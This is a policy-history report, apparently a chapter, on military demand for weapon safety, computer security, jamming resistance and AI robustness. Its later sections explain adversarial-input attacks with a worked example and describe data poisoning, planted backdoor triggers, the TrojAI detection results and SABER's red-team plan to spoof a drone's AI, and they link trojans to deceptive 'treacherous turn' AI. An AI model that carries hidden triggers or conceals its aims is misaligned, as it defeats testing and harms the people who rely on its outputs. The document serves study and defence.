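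The House Armed Services Committee's panel doubted that anyone knew those odds. To save space, the designers had arranged the warheads around the third-stage motor, which used a propellant that could itself detonate. The Navy also loaded missiles into submarines with the warheads already attached. If a crane dropped one and the motor exploded, fragments might set off the explosive in the warheads. A propellant that was far harder to detonate would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. The panel asked for a national review of whether to redesign the missile, and for the data needed to decide.

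It also noted that the range lost by making the missile safer depended on the requirement to carry eight warheads. If arms treaties led the Navy to load fewer, a safer version could fly even farther than the existing missile. Officials could therefore have eased the tradeoff by requiring fewer warheads, although that was much easier to see in 1990, with the Cold War ending, than in 1983.

The panel's criticism of the institutions may matter more for AI than its criticism of the missile. Two existing groups dealt with each weapon's safety, but the military service that used the weapon always chaired them, and most members reported to that service. Pentagon policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so in practice the operational requirements limited how safe a weapon would be. Walske's numbers set a standard for accidental nuclear detonation, but there was no numerical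 standard for the spread of plutonium. The panel wanted independent "red teams" to challenge each design and to take disputes directly to the defence and energy secretaries if they could not be settled lower down.

*Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 assessment by the advocacy group Los Alamos Study Group, found that weapon retirements and other changes had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. Much of the improvement came from scrapping old weapons that the military no longer needed, while the W88 warhead kept its conventional explosive.

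### The Orange Book

The Pentagon became interested in secure computers because it feared espionage. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, so an unauthorised user or a hostile program might read secret files. In 1972 a panel working for the Air Force estimated that the service was losing $100 million a year because no existing computer could safely hold information at several levels of secrecy, and proposed an $8 million research programme (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*).

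The Air Force funded David Bell and Leonard LaPadula to produce what became the standard mathematical definition of security. Its first rule, "no read up", prevents a user cleared for secret files from reading top-secret ones. Its second, "no write down", prevents a program that can read secret files from writing to unclassified ones, because a hostile program might be hidden inside a useful one and copy secrets to a place where a spy could collect them.

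The Pentagon built these rules into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book and published in its definitive version in 1985. It graded systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. Systems in the B grades had to enforce the secrecy rules on every user. For A1, the developer also had to show, partly by mathematical proof using approved software, that the system's specification was consistent with the security model.

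The rules did much less for integrity, which means keeping data from being wrongly altered. Suppose a program with confidential clearance gains access to a computer containing a top-secret list of targets. "No read up" stops the program from reading the list, but "no write down" doesn't stop it from changing the list, because that would be writing up. Unless another control prevents it, the program can corrupt the list even though the list stays secret.

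Integrity mattered more to businesses than secrecy did. A payroll clerk can commit fraud by inventing an employee and paying him, without leaking any information. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial practice. They argued that a hierarchy of secrecy levels could not capture what businesses meant by integrity, and that protecting it needed separate mechanisms.

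The military had not completely overlooked integrity. Researchers at Mitre, a government contractor, modelled it in the early 1970s, but it never had the same prominence. Officials responded to the criticism with a meeting that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. One of the sponsors was the National Computer Security Center, which evaluated products against the Orange Book. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes, credits Clark and Wilson with shifting the field's attention from military policies to other requirements. The military's priorities shaped the field for years, but two outsiders could still change its direction with a good argument.

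Defence money also steered formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what it should. Agencies concerned with secrecy paid for much of the early American work. The Orange Book had once been expected to require proof that the program matched its specification, but this turned out to be too hard, and its A1 rating required proof of the design only. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the main proof programs, called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, defended the choice. He argued that a proof about the code was irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so finding errors in the design would bring benefits soonest.

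Official approval could also be a burden. Once the Computer Security Center endorsed a verification tool, the tool's developers had to convert it to run on an ageing type of computer that the centre used, and export controls then limited who could use it. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's computer security effort, complained that this "burned up everybody's energy" without advancing the technology.

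The weak demand for the finished products is harder to reconcile with the idea that militaries pay for properties an enemy tests, since secrecy was such a property. The first A1 system, from Honeywell, sold fewer than 30 copies. Digital Equipment Corporation built another, tested it successfully with outside users and then cancelled it for lack of a market. People MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed said that government offices would ask for strong security in their requests for proposals and later waive or weaken the requirement. Evaluation could take years, so a certified system was expensive and already dated when it went on sale. This deterred buyers, and the smaller market raised prices further.

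The military's two decades of research up to 1995 did prove useful later, however. CSIAC reports that a later programme from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, showed that formal methods could effectively secure military systems. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes a newer DARPA programme, PROVERS, that aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers.

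### What would otherwise have been studied

Whether military money delayed work on integrity depends on what would have been funded without it, and historians of physics have argued over claims of that kind since the late 1980s.

*Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020), citing the historian Paul Forman, puts the military's share of funding for academic physics research at 96 per cent in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Forman argued that physicists only imagined they were choosing their own problems, while their sponsors drew them towards devices and techniques of military use and away from fundamental questions. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) summarises a 1993 book in which Stuart Leslie sided with Forman and argued that the military set the paradigm for postwar American science in many disciplines.

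Daniel Kevles, another historian, objected to the idea of distortion itself. He argued that calling physics distorted assumes there is a course it would have followed if left alone, and no such course exists. Physicists have always worked for patrons of some kind, and those who took military contracts were doing physics by their profession's own standards.

Joan Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the archived papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields most often cited by people who believe military funding distorted physics. The physicists who worked on military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions at the same time. Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes a 2015 article by Benjamin Wilson, who argues that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear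 optics. *Cold War science* also notes that half of the Office of Naval Research's research and development money went to nonmilitary research.

Bromberg gives good evidence that device work did not crowd out fundamental work altogether. That evidence can't show which fundamental questions the same people would have chosen with a different sponsor, because one source supplied 98 per cent of the money and there is hardly anyone with other funding to compare them with.

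Computer security offers a somewhat better comparison, because banks had their own money and wanted something different from what the Pentagon wanted. Their preferences suggest that without the Pentagon, the field would have addressed integrity, a neglected property, sooner. But MacKenzie and Pottinger also found that commercial users were content with fairly low assurance and had little interest in formal proof, so without military money there would probably have been less formal verification in the 1970s and 1980s.

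### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic logic was adapted from Safeguard, a system for destroying Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in airspace crowded with friendly planes.

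The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Then, in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot units used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for people to handle each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Hawley thinks the Army drew the wrong lesson from its good luck. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known hazards of automation in air defence and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, without success. After the war, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

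During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft. In the first case, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that they would get a second look before units fired.

This precaution played a part in the next accident. Electromagnetic interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the units below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead. A person was in charge throughout, but he did not realise that his order would cause a launch.

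The two incidents killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But it also found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed "very poorly", that air defence units shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than it suited this war. Crews had been "trained to trust the system's software", but there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

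Patriot's record looks much worse when losses are counted per engagement rather than per sortie. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, a rate that few peacetime tests would reveal. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted the same two losses as 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, because the system had fired at only eleven targets. The second figure is more useful for deciding how far to trust the system's recommendations to fire.

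The identification problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the board said it "remains puzzled" that the problem never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Part of the reason may be that the Army ran the batteries, while the people who died were flying for the Navy and for Britain. This is an inference, though, and Hawley puts more weight on overconfidence, rigid development schedules and personnel rules that reassign crews before they become expert.

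The Army laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and raising crews' expertise, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, and the Defense Science Board largely agreed. Some of this happened. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding oversight to firing decisions, and teaching crews to question what the software tells them. The Air Force also took over approval of Patriot shots. But as of 2017, training was not substantially longer, crews still moved on too soon, and tests of new software still produced the same kinds of mistakes, especially in unscripted situations.

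In another friendly fire incident, on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that all six crew members ejected safely. The incident should not yet be counted against Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that a Patriot was generally suspected, but also cites anonymous sources who blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

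### The argument after three cases

These histories most strongly support the premise that buyers give too little weight to harm to others. An accident while loading a Trident missile could contaminate people who had no say in the choice of its range, and the people reviewing its safety answered largely to the Navy, which wanted that range. The Patriot case also supports this premise if the Army would have acted faster to protect its own aircraft.

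These cases weaken the premise that buyers pay for what helps them win. It describes the W88 well, but it does not explain why government offices passed over computers designed to keep out spies, or why a cheap electrical safety system took so long to reach half the stockpile. Delay, price and a preference for new equipment over repairs caused much of what went wrong in those cases, and they could just as easily hold back resistance to jamming.

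Testability also matters less than the argument assumes. The government adopted Walske's limits even though they applied to events too rare to test directly. If anything, the strict evaluation behind an A1 rating made those computers less attractive to buyers. Detonation had a numerical limit and plutonium had none, and that difference does suggest that a written standard helps even when nobody can fully verify that a weapon meets it.

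These cases are only a partial guide to AI. Famous failures are better documented than quiet successes, so the cases probably make the military look worse than it is. None of the machines learned dispositions of its own, so the cases are much more relevant to reliability and control than to corrigibility or honesty.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading. They didn't make a warhead more destructive or more likely to reach its target, and they added one more thing that could go wrong in a war. American forces accepted them because President Kennedy, who was worried about what his own side might do, insisted. It helped that usable hardware already existed, that the programme cost about $23 million, and that the money came through a civilian agency's budget. So far no president has pushed for corrigibility as Kennedy did for the locks, and its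 supporters can't yet offer a president a finished device with a price and a delivery date.

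## Robustness to jamming and adversarial inputs

Unlike corrigibility, robustness to jamming is already available as a finished product with a known price. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a camera and small computer, costing about $50 to $100, that can steer a drone into its target after the radio link fails. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar for the think tank CSIS, reports that the company was working with dozens of drone makers by early 2025. If militaries pay for the properties an enemy tests, the pattern should be clearest for robustness, since Russian units jam drones every day and Ukrainian units can count their losses.

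### What a jammed drone loses

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view drone, or FPV, whose operator wears goggles and sees through its front camera. A radio link carries commands to the drone and video back. A jammer drowns out one or both signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so the operator can't steer the drone, can't see where it is going, or both.

Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months of flying first-person-view (FPV) drones as a foreign volunteer. To save money, the makers of basic FPVs left out the compass, the satellite receiver and the inertial navigation system, which tracks position by measuring the craft's own movements. The drones had no onboard navigation to fall back on, so a navigator told the pilot where to go.

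Larger drones and guided rockets also use satellite navigation, whose signals are so weak when they reach the ground that they are easy to drown out. A jammed receiver gives no position. Spoofing can do more damage because it makes the receiver give a false position, and the drone flies to the wrong place without any sign of a fault.

CSIS found that Russian units use portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, and large generator-powered ones to cover far wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the radio link, especially when a drone drops towards its target, so a drone that can finish an attack without the link is useful even where there is no jammer.

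Engineers have replaced the lost functions one at a time. For navigation they use the drone's camera. In visual odometry, a computer tracks how features on the ground shift between frames and calculates how far the drone has moved. Small errors add up, so on long flights the computer also compares the view with stored satellite images and terrain data. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones do this to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres deep along the border, on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. The method needs a detailed view of the ground, so Skydio, an American drone company, could at first use its version only below 30 metres. It later raised the limit to 300 metres.

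Onboard target recognition helps the operator by using a model trained on images to pick out vehicles, guns and people. Its range in combat averages about a kilometre, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. Once the operator confirms the target and flips a switch, terminal guidance takes over, with one algorithm tracking the target in the image and another flying the drone.

Such a cheap computer is enough because the drone has to steer itself only briefly. If the operator locks on from a kilometre away and the jammer reaches 250 metres, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour spends only nine seconds under jamming. Crossing a jammed area on the way to the target requires even less intelligence. VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through.

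The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* points out that much of what people call AI here is machine learning trained for narrow, predictable tasks. In 2026, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* found that nobody had yet fielded a drone that does the whole job itself, from planning a route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U came closest.

The other remedy is to control the drone through a thin glass fibre that it unwinds as it flies, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jajcay put the cost of a drone with ten kilometres of cable at about twice that of a radio model, and the cable can snag or tangle if the drone turns back. But the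 operator keeps control all the way to the target, whereas a drone on terminal guidance cannot be recalled once its link is lost. A buyer who cares only about hits can therefore pay for controllability without intending to.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most widely quoted figures come from the CSIS study, whose interviewees put the hit rate of ordinary remote-controlled drones at 10 to 20 per cent and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but some of the companies sell the guidance, and the figures are based on interviews rather than a published count of flights. The study also reports a three- to fourfold improvement, which is consistent with a starting rate of 20 per cent but not 10.

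Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. A guided drone only needs to land within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank without destroying it. And highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 per cent without guidance, which suggests some of the gain comes from helping average pilots rather than from defeating jammers.

By Jajcay's own count, his team hit the intended target on 43 per cent of its sorties and lost 31 per cent to enemy jamming. It lost about another 3 per cent to Ukrainian jammers and at least 3 per cent more to interference from other drones. The count covers one team in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front in 2024 and 2025. It leaves out sorties the team refused because of weather, faults or interference, and including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent.

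Without enemy jamming, this team's hit rate would have been roughly 62 per cent (43/69), assuming the sorties that jamming brought down had succeeded as often as the rest. That is a large gain, but still below CSIS's 70 to 80 per cent. Onboard guidance could close some of the remaining gap, because it also helps with clumsy piloting and with hills that block the signal.

Guidance is worth buying even if it improves hit rates much less than manufacturers claim. Jajcay put the materials for one sortie at about $500, so at a 43 per cent hit rate, each hit cost roughly $1,160. Adding a $100 guidance module raises the cost of a sortie to $600, but lowers the cost per hit if the hit rate rises above 52 per cent.

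In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 per cent of a total of nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, though Kyiv had published no target. The newsletter Trench Art says large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on FPVs and in 2026 on longer-range drones, and argues that it has largely solved the problem Jajcay described. That may be right, but there is no published hit rate for the newer drones to compare with his.

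Jamming has also made expensive Western weapons less effective. Ukraine's armed forces gave researchers at the British institute RUSI hit rates for GMLRS, an American rocket guided by satellite and inertial navigation. The rate fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russian air defences improved over the same period, so jamming explains only part of the decline.

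Russia has also worked on resisting jamming, and each side's progress gives the other a reason to spend more. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attribute the improvement to satellite-related upgrades.

### The survivability requirement

The United States had rules about surviving enemy action long before this war. In 2004, when roadside bombs were killing soldiers in Iraq, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set key performance parameters for force protection and survivability for any crewed system likely to face "asymmetric" threats. The survivability parameter later also covered electronic and cyber attack.

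A parameter of this kind requires drafters to consider survival, but they still have to decide what the system must survive. For example, Skydio told CSIS that it had designed its X2 drone around American military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected battlefields were Iraq and Afghanistan and there was little or no jamming. The X2 therefore used fixed frequencies. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range, and the drone gained a bad reputation among Ukrainian forces. Skydio says it had warned of this. The company has an obvious reason to blame its customer's requirements, but its account is consistent with the dates.

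The drone Skydio built to an American military requirement failed under jamming. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine and built a successor, the X10D, that resists jamming and navigates without GPS. The company sells mainly to commercial buyers and public-safety agencies, and its target recognition grew out of software for filming athletes. The drone that worked therefore came from a largely civilian product line, corrected by experience in the war, rather than from the military requirement.

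The requirement that drones withstand jamming seems to have weakened more than the priority the military gives it. The Pentagon is shutting down JCIDS, the joint process behind the parameter, so each service decides whether to require this of its drones. The war in Ukraine has given the services good reason to do so, but their programme managers can now trade the requirement away more easily. The 2004 law does not replace the parameter, because Congress wrote it for crewed systems. NSPM-11 calls for robust AI in general terms but sets no level of jamming that systems must withstand.

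Ukraine tests equipment by trying it out under jamming. In 2024 the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a Ukrainian range while seven powerful jammers ran at once. The drone passed, then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found an air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets hit. Ukraine ordered more than 200, although the company could build only 120 a year. A country at peace can run the same trial, but it has to guess which jammers an enemy would use.

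### Adversarial inputs

A drone that no longer needs a radio link relies on a model to interpret camera images, and an enemy can attack that too. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage, and Ukrainian engineers already retrain their recognition models frequently to keep up with new ones. Machine-learning researchers study a more precise form of deception, in which the attacker works out which change to the input will most degrade the model's performance.

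Robustness to such attacks has a formal definition. Let f be the model, x an image and y its correct label. Let S be the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel's brightness by up to 2 per cent or adding a sticker of a certain size. Ordinary error is the share of images for which f(x) is wrong. Adversarial error is the share for which at least one change δ in S makes f(x + δ) wrong. To train a robust model, engineers look for parameters that minimise the average, over all images, of

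max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y),

where the loss is a measure of how wrong the answer is. They train against the worst permitted version of each picture instead of the picture itself.

An attacker can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size typically does. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. A picture of a tank scores 0.15. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.02 mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by about 0.006. But an attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel by the same 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.2, to −0.05, and the model no longer reports a tank. A drone using such a model could pass thousands of test flights in rain and dust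 and still have this weakness.

The definition also explains why laboratory defences have a poor record. Nobody can try every change in S, so testers run the attacks they know and count the failures. That count gives only a lower bound on the adversarial error, so a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obscuring the information that standard attacks use to find harmful changes. The researchers adapted their attacks to each of these seven defences and broke six completely and one partly.

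The attacks described so far are all evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, so the damage occurs before deployment. The poisoned model may simply perform worse, which ordinary testing can reveal.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor or trojan, is harder to find because the model works normally until the trigger appears. Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe a road-sign model trained with a few extra stop signs, each bearing a yellow square and labelled as a speed limit. The model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies those with the square. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives a military example, in which a model distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. An attacker can plant a trigger by poisoning the training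 data or, with access to the model, by editing it directly.

### GARD

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019. It gave the example of a self-driving car whose model mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA (2019) said existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was meant to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, build defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and test them in realistic scenarios. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team, on a four-year contract worth several million dollars.

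DARPA's GARD programme was winding down by March 2024. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it for the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, described the threat of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. He said that GARD had produced "state-of-the-art defenses" and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's central AI office.

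"State-of-the-art" only means better than other defences, which had set a low standard. DARPA's *GARD* mostly lists products for evaluating and developing defences: a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox, a set of images of adversarial patches, and practice defences from Google for researchers to attack. These address the complaint about weak testing quite well, but none provides the guaranteed robustness that the programme is named for.

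GARD fits the funding claim only loosely. In 2025, a year after it ended, Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer managing DARPA's next programme in the field, told prospective contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings. The military had therefore funded this kind of robustness for years, though no enemy is known to have tested it. DARPA's job is to anticipate surprises, and it is easy to imagine an enemy using a sticker to fool an AI system. A research manager could in principle make a similar case for studying models that resist correction, with about as little battlefield evidence.

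### TrojAI

IARPA, which does for American intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the military, presented its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme to researchers in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that government agencies often get their models from someone else and can't inspect the training, so IARPA wanted a way to examine the finished model.

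The programme was designed to address the problem of weak testing. Testers at the standards agency NIST trained large numbers of models, some clean and some with triggers. They gave one batch to the research teams and withheld another. Each team submitted a detector as sealed software, and the testers ran it on the withheld models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. From 2022 the programme also covered ways to remove triggers.

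Two detection methods performed best in the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach.

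One experiment in the report shows that a detector's high score may not hold when triggers are less reliable. Teams had developed their detectors on language models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and the four best teams' detectors separated clean models from compromised ones perfectly. When the testers tried 12 models whose triggers worked less often, some detectors still did well, but the worst fell to roughly random guessing. An attacker with many chances might accept a trigger that works half the time. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on simpler language models most detectors lost little accuracy on the weaker triggers.

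Removing a trigger without harming the rest of the model remains an unsolved problem. TrojAI's researchers could reduce the danger but couldn't be sure that a repaired model was free of triggers. They describe large language models as a "security crisis", because the possible triggers include abstract ideas and the course of a conversation, and defences are not keeping pace with the models. The programme didn't test models with more than seven billion parameters, so it didn't cover the leading models of recent years. The Pentagon now wants new commercial models within 30 days of release, so it will be using systems that TrojAI's methods can't show to be free of triggers.

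This is a respectable research result, but it is discouraging for a buyer. Intelligence agencies wanted the property, paid for more than four years of work on it, tested that work carefully and still didn't get it. If the programme had asked for a certificate instead of running a competition, the agencies might have wrongly believed they had it.

### SABER

DARPA launched its next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, so little was known about how the attacks would work in a war. SABER therefore pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack working military systems in realistic settings.

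*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned nine-month exercises in which a red team can combine physical, cyber, electronic, and adversarial-input attacks. In the first, the team tries to slow down or stop a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it exploits the remedy for jamming, which is to have a drone rely on its onboard AI. The team electronically cuts the operator's control, then feeds the AI misleading sensor data. A drone with a working link might survive the misleading data, because the operator could see that something was wrong.

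Bastian scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 kilometres an hour to 10, so P is also 0.5. Then R is 2. The target for the last experiment in each exercise is 40 per cent above the starting score, or 2.8 here. To reach it with the same time and cost, the team would have to slow the vehicle to about 1.4 kilometres an hour. It could also leave the speed at 10 and make the attack much faster and cheaper to prepare.

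The score measures the attackers' progress. DARPA asked bidders only for tools and techniques to attack AI, so somebody else will have to pay to fix the weaknesses they find. This division of work is reasonable, since nobody can fix an unknown weakness, but SABER could succeed and still leave every system it tests as vulnerable as before. SABER also covers only models that recognise and classify things, not the language models now spreading through headquarters.

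Proposals for SABER were due in May 2025 and the work lasts 24 months, so it should still be under way. DARPA does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. Part of the programme is classified, so some findings may never become public.

In slides describing the situation after GARD, Bastian wrote that forces were using AI on the battlefield "without knowing the risks" and that the Pentagon had an established sequence for testing a weapon's cybersecurity but no equivalent for attacks on its AI. The Pentagon also lacked a range for such tests and guidelines for certifying the testers. A programme manager seeking money has a reason to stress the gap, but DARPA is unlikely to have exaggerated it this much after spending years on the subject.

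Militaries do seem to ask for robustness, as is often claimed, but that claim is a much weaker guide to what they get. They got results against jamming, where the enemy tests their systems every day and failures are obvious within hours. Progress on adversarial inputs has been slower, but that technical problem is also much harder, so motive doesn't explain the whole difference.

### What civilians gained

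GARD's tools are free, so a hospital or a carmaker can run the same tests as an arms company. The toolbox helps companies test their models against evasion, poisoning, and attempts to copy a model or extract its training data (DARPA, 2021). It began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, and Google and IBM were already working on the subject. Defence money probably improved the tools and got them finished sooner, but some version of them would have existed without it.

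TrojAI published its datasets and leaderboard, though Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped more outside researchers would get involved. Its most useful discovery for civilians may be the "natural trojan", a learned shortcut that can act like a planted trigger even though no enemy planted it. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Some methods for finding sabotage can therefore also find ordinary mistakes, including ones that would matter in a car or a clinic.

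Civilians will probably get less from SABER, because the Pentagon will not want to share a list of ways to disable an American military drone.

This work may also benefit alignment research. A model with a hidden trigger behaves well in tests and badly later, and alignment researchers fear the same from a model that conceals its aims. Reese and colleagues list "treacherous turn" behaviour as a subject for future work, borrowing the alignment term for a system that cooperates only until it no longer has to. They also found that simple statistical probes of a language model's internal activity could usually detect when a planted behaviour was about to occur. But the testers already had examples of that behaviour to train the probes on. Nobody would have examples for the drone that learned to prefer valleys out of radio contact, and there may be no single trigger to find.

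## Human control in the rules on autonomous weapons

A drone that keeps flying when its radio link fails solves a problem for its operator, but the operator can no longer stop it. The Department of Defense has had a written policy on such weapons since it issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It later replaced the directive with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

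The directive is evidence against the claim that militaries neglect human control. In 2012, the Pentagon made human judgment the directive's first requirement, even though no enemy was defeating American weapons by exploiting a lack of it. The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of control the directive requires.

Both versions define an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship the operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that hunted for enemy radars,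 was arguably already autonomous under this definition.

The directive requires designers to make sure that the people who command and use a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

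Neither version defines "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is fair, since a ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles needs more automation than a pilot over a city. But a programme manager can't measure appropriateness on a test range, so in practice the more specific rules provide the control.

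### What changed in 2023

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Finish within the time that commanders and operators intend, or else stop or ask | The same, plus limits on geographic area and other conditions |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing their own targets | No separate rule |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised systems defending crewed bases and vehicles, provided they don't select people as targets | Supervised systems that target equipment only, now including those that defend uncrewed vehicles |
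| Correcting a weapon already in use | Test it again after any change | The same, plus proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

Losing the communications rule probably matters less than it seems to. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone that began picking its own targets whenever the link dropped would have such a mode, so it would need senior review. Even under the 2012 version, senior officials could approve a weapon that broke the rule. Still, designers have lost a plain instruction, and the remaining test depends on how the weapon was intended to function.

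Much of the directive is about robustness. Both versions require realistic trials against adaptive adversaries, and both list jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. The 2023 version adds that AI in weapons must be resilient against adversarial attacks and that even systems with no survivability requirement must undergo suitable testing.

They also explained that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than never firing. This is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but it resembles the nuclear policy of "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", under which operational requirements usually took priority over safety.

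The 2023 version also changed the wording on loss of control, though this got less attention. The 2012 version repeatedly told designers to guard against "loss of control of the system", and only sometimes added "to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorised parties interfering with the system. The older phrase could also cover a weapon that nobody controls, not just interference by hackers or enemies. The change may only have been editorial, since the document deals with unintended behaviour elsewhere.

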